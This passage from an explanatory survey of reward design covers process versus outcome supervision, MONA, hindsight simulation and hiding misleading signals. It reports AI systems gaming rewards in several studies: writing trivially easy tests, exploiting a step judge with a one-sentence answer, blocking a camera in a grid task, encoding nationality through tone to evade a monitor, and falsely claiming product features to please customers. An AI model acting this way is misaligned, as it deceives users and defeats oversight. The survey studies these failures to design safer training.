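Both kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers led to faulty reasoning more often when the answer was right. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model worked out that he uses six masks a day, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still gave the right total for two days. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the checkers often disagreed. One figure, 19.8 per cent, would be 7.9 per cent if both checkers had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one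 was enough.

The reward model trained on final answers agreed with people's marks on the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the labels it had learned from only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When the researchers trained the language model on this reward model's scores instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. Outcome labels had led the reward model to credit good steps, the opposite of what happens with the lamp. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, a bad step such as manipulating a user can improve the result.

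*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and much more feedback. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model built on GPT-4 learned to predict these marks. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer to 72.9 per cent of questions, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers.

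Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, with the large reward model as the judge. The models trained only on whether the final answer was correct did worst. Those trained on one label per solution, based on whether the judge found any mistake, did better, because checking the answer misses faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer. Those trained on a label for each step did best. The same judge supplied both kinds of label, so the further improvement came from showing where the mistake was. A poor measure and poorly placed credit had therefore each made the reward models worse.

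This is good evidence that step marks make a reward model more accurate, but weaker evidence that they make training safer. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so no language model could learn to exploit the scores. They also counted right final answers without measuring faulty reasoning behind them. They told the labellers the correct final answer, so even the step marks weren't independent of the result.

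### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Later work supports the warning that mathematics is a special case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning on a set of competition problems. When they had to say which of two responses was better, however, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation, at a rate of 26.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2 per cent for a much smaller model. With only two options, a model can easily be right by luck.

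Even in mathematics, a right answer can be poor evidence of good reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a program checked every step of a model's solutions to school-level problems. Among right answers, the reasoning was invalid in 0.5 per cent of cases for problems with 15 operations, 7.5 per cent for those with 20 and 31.6 per cent for those with 23. Training for twice as long didn't change this. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives much higher figures, between 44 and 63 per cent for school word problems, but it counts reasoning as flawed whenever its own quality score falls below 0.8, so the two papers' percentages can't be compared.

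Outcome feedback can still teach a model to find mistakes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work became better at locating the first wrong step. The gains averaged 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for agents' work, which was less than for mathematics. An agent can fail because it left something out or didn't gather enough evidence, and then there may be no single wrong step to find.

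There is also a theoretical case against marking each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the length of the episode. The paper also proves that an advantage function can serve as an ideal reward for steps when a verifier is available or the model can be run onwards from each step. Both proofs concern the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the steps, so they don't help if the result is the wrong thing to reward.

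### Steps that only look sound

Process feedback usually comes from a learned model that scores each step, and the agent can learn to exploit that model too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using only such scores as the reward. They ran the experiment with two scoring models.

The scoring model Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. During a language model's training, Skywork's score for its solutions rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded 4 per cent. To find out what the language model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so about 43 per cent of the gain came from style.

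The other scoring model, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step. Within 100 training steps, the language model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This earned a perfect score because the sentence contains no mistake. Lightman and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem while collecting their data, when some solutions went on indefinitely with reasonable steps that made little progress. They had a separate "neutral" label for correct steps that make no progress, but got their best results by counting these steps as positive. Counting them this way is harmless when the scores are used to choose among finished solutions, but it would reward stalling if a model were trained on the scores.

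The low share of right answers is partly due to the setting, since competition problems are very hard for such a small model. There was also no comparison run with outcome feedback. The one-sentence answer is more convincing evidence because it clearly wasn't a failed attempt to solve the problem.

This risk helped lead the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to drop process reward models after trying them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether a step was correct, and impossible to stop the model from exploiting a learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding reasoning with fixed rules instead, and says that this leaves out tasks for which a reliable reward is hard to construct. Proofs are one such task because they may have no final answer to check. For proofs, the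 same company's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) returned to a learned judge of the reasoning, with a second check on whether the mistakes it reports are real.

Other methods combine the two kinds of feedback. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores only to rank wrong answers against one another. If three wrong answers have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it subtracts their average to get bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. These sum to zero, so fluent steps give wrong answers as a group no advantage over right ones. This protects against the dummy handle but not against jamming, because an episode with a jammed lamp would count as a right answer. *VeriGate* (2026), which also combines the two, notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit only when the outcome check is trustworthy.

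### Approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use process feedback to prevent plans like jamming the lamp, including plans that the judge wouldn't recognise as bad. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

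so a reward at step 10 can reinforce an action at step 1. MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's approval in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer considers the action's later effects, but training doesn't credit the action with later rewards. In the valve example, the reward for a green lamp counts only toward the action at step 10. The agent's only reward at step 1 is the overseer's approval, so jamming the lamp is rewarded only if the overseer thinks it's a good idea.

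MONA conflicts with return decomposition because its overseer must not base approval on what actually happened. RUDDER would reward jamming as soon as the agent did it, so even an agent that considered only immediate reward would learn to jam.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three test environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program that must pass those tests. It earns a reward if the tests are correct, even if they cover very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

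In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the decision that earned the reward, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor didn't detect. The model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decision, and the model did about as well as was possible without that information.

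The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that the original researchers released. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes. Agents with MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

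Results this clean depend on good approval. Farquhar and colleagues also tried rewarding each rewritten loan application according to how well a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from it. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the approval depended on results. In Camera Dropbox, approval came from the values of a policy that already behaved as intended. Adding noise to this approval made the task harder to learn, though a somewhat longer planning horizon could still give good behaviour.

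Heath replaced this perfect approval with a learned approval score, the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. A predictor of cheating also needs examples that somebody has recognised as cheating, which MONA was designed not to need.

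MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, and in the valve example it wouldn't learn to use the pump. MONA also doesn't protect against a single action that looks good but isn't, such as turning the dummy handle, flattering a user, or writing a program that just contains the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

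### Judging after more has happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend the opposite, which is to show evaluators more of the consequences before they judge. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence that prediction. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards advice that raises people's hopes, whether or not it helps them.

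Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation uses a model to simulate what a person does with the advice and what happens next. The evaluator then rates the advice after seeing the simulated outcome. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the adviser gains nothing by misdescribing a product if the simulated outcome depends on what the product is really like.

They tested this on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer with a particular requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, chooses one of three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.56.

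Another language model played the customers and evaluators during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose almost to its maximum, but the average value to the customer fell to −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to say that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. With simulated hindsight, the average value was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the small model being trained produced the simulation, instead of a model ten times as large.

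Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally before they learned the outcome, so collecting more immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. The study used assigned requirements and prewritten answers, and nobody had to live with a bad purchase, but the effects are large.

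Judging results works here because the first visible consequence, a satisfied customer, is misleading, and a later one isn't. The equivalent for the jammed lamp would be to wait until someone turns on a tap. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees the rewards of the next $N$ steps, the estimated difference in value between two advisers is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

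With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the evaluator sees those rewards correctly. If the lamp stays jammed for 50 steps and the evaluator watches only the lamp, waiting that long doesn't help.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight brings back the incentive for long deceptive plans, and cite their loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker. That finding is compatible with the shopping experiment, which scored later outcomes by what the customer really wanted. The loan experiment scored them by a record that favoured some nationalities, so a higher score meant a worse decision. Showing evaluators more of the consequences helps when the later ones are closer to what people want and harder for the agent to fake. Hindsight also exposes evaluators to outcome bias. Simulating several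 outcomes for each decision would reduce this bias by averaging out luck.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) supports the emphasis on what evaluators can see. It tested whether a better judge was enough to supervise agents with open-ended goals and found that it wasn't. The paper suggests that the limit may be the information the judge receives.

In some recent methods, "hindsight" means something else. *RELACE* (2026) and *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) score an agent's recorded action a second time with its consequence added to the text. *RELACE* adds the final observation, and the other method adds what came back straight after the action. The change in the action's score helps assign credit, so these methods address the timing of reward, not misleading results.

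### Hiding the misleading sign

An easier remedy is to remove the sign from the reward model's input, as Christiano and colleagues did when they blacked out the score in their Atari games. The Seaquest experiment doesn't test this, because its reward model had already learned from screens that showed the score.

In the valve example, hiding the lamp from the reward model could work if the training data contains no jamming. Suppose the model receives the agent's actions but not the lamp, while people still mark episodes by the lamp. From episodes without jamming, it correctly learns to give 0.9 for opening the valve and 0.2 for skipping it. But once jammed episodes enter the data, it learns to give 1 for jamming, because people can still see the lamp and mark every one of those episodes as good.

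The hidden information can also leak through something else. In the loan environment, the model never saw the applicant's nationality when it made its decision, but during ordinary training it learned to pass the information to itself in the tone of the summary. If the judgement depends on the hidden feature, the reward model has to rely on something worse, as it did when Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the model for their feeding robot.

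### Which remedy for which fault

The table compares the main remedies, including some from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Fixes reward at the wrong time? | Fixes reward on the wrong thing? | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return decomposition | yes | no | the return of many episodes | teaches jamming faster |
| counterfactual credit | yes | no | varied behaviour or a simulator | credits jamming as a real cause of the green lamp |
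| marks on steps | yes | yes, if the judge understands the steps | a judge for every step | rewards steps that only look sound |
| MONA | yes, through approval | yes, for plans whose payoff comes later | an overseer with foresight | misses good plans, allows single-step tricks |
| hindsight simulation | no | yes, if later consequences are more honest | a model of what happens next | the agent can fake the later consequences too |
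| hiding the sign | no | sometimes | knowing which sign misleads | people still judge by it, or the information leaks |
| inspecting some episodes | no | yes | access to the true result | the reward model can't detect the jamming |
| asking for reasons | no | yes, if the reasons are accurate | people who know why they chose | people leave out what influenced them |

Some of these remedies work well together. Engineers could use inspections or simulated hindsight to correct the totals, then use return decomposition to deliver the corrected reward sooner.

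In the valve example, judging results is better for someone who can check the pipe, because the agent can then learn to use the pump and gains nothing from the lamp or the dummy handle. Judging decisions is better for someone who can see only the lamp but understands the plumbing. Neither method gives a safe reward if the person judging can't check the pipe and can't tell a valve from a dummy handle.
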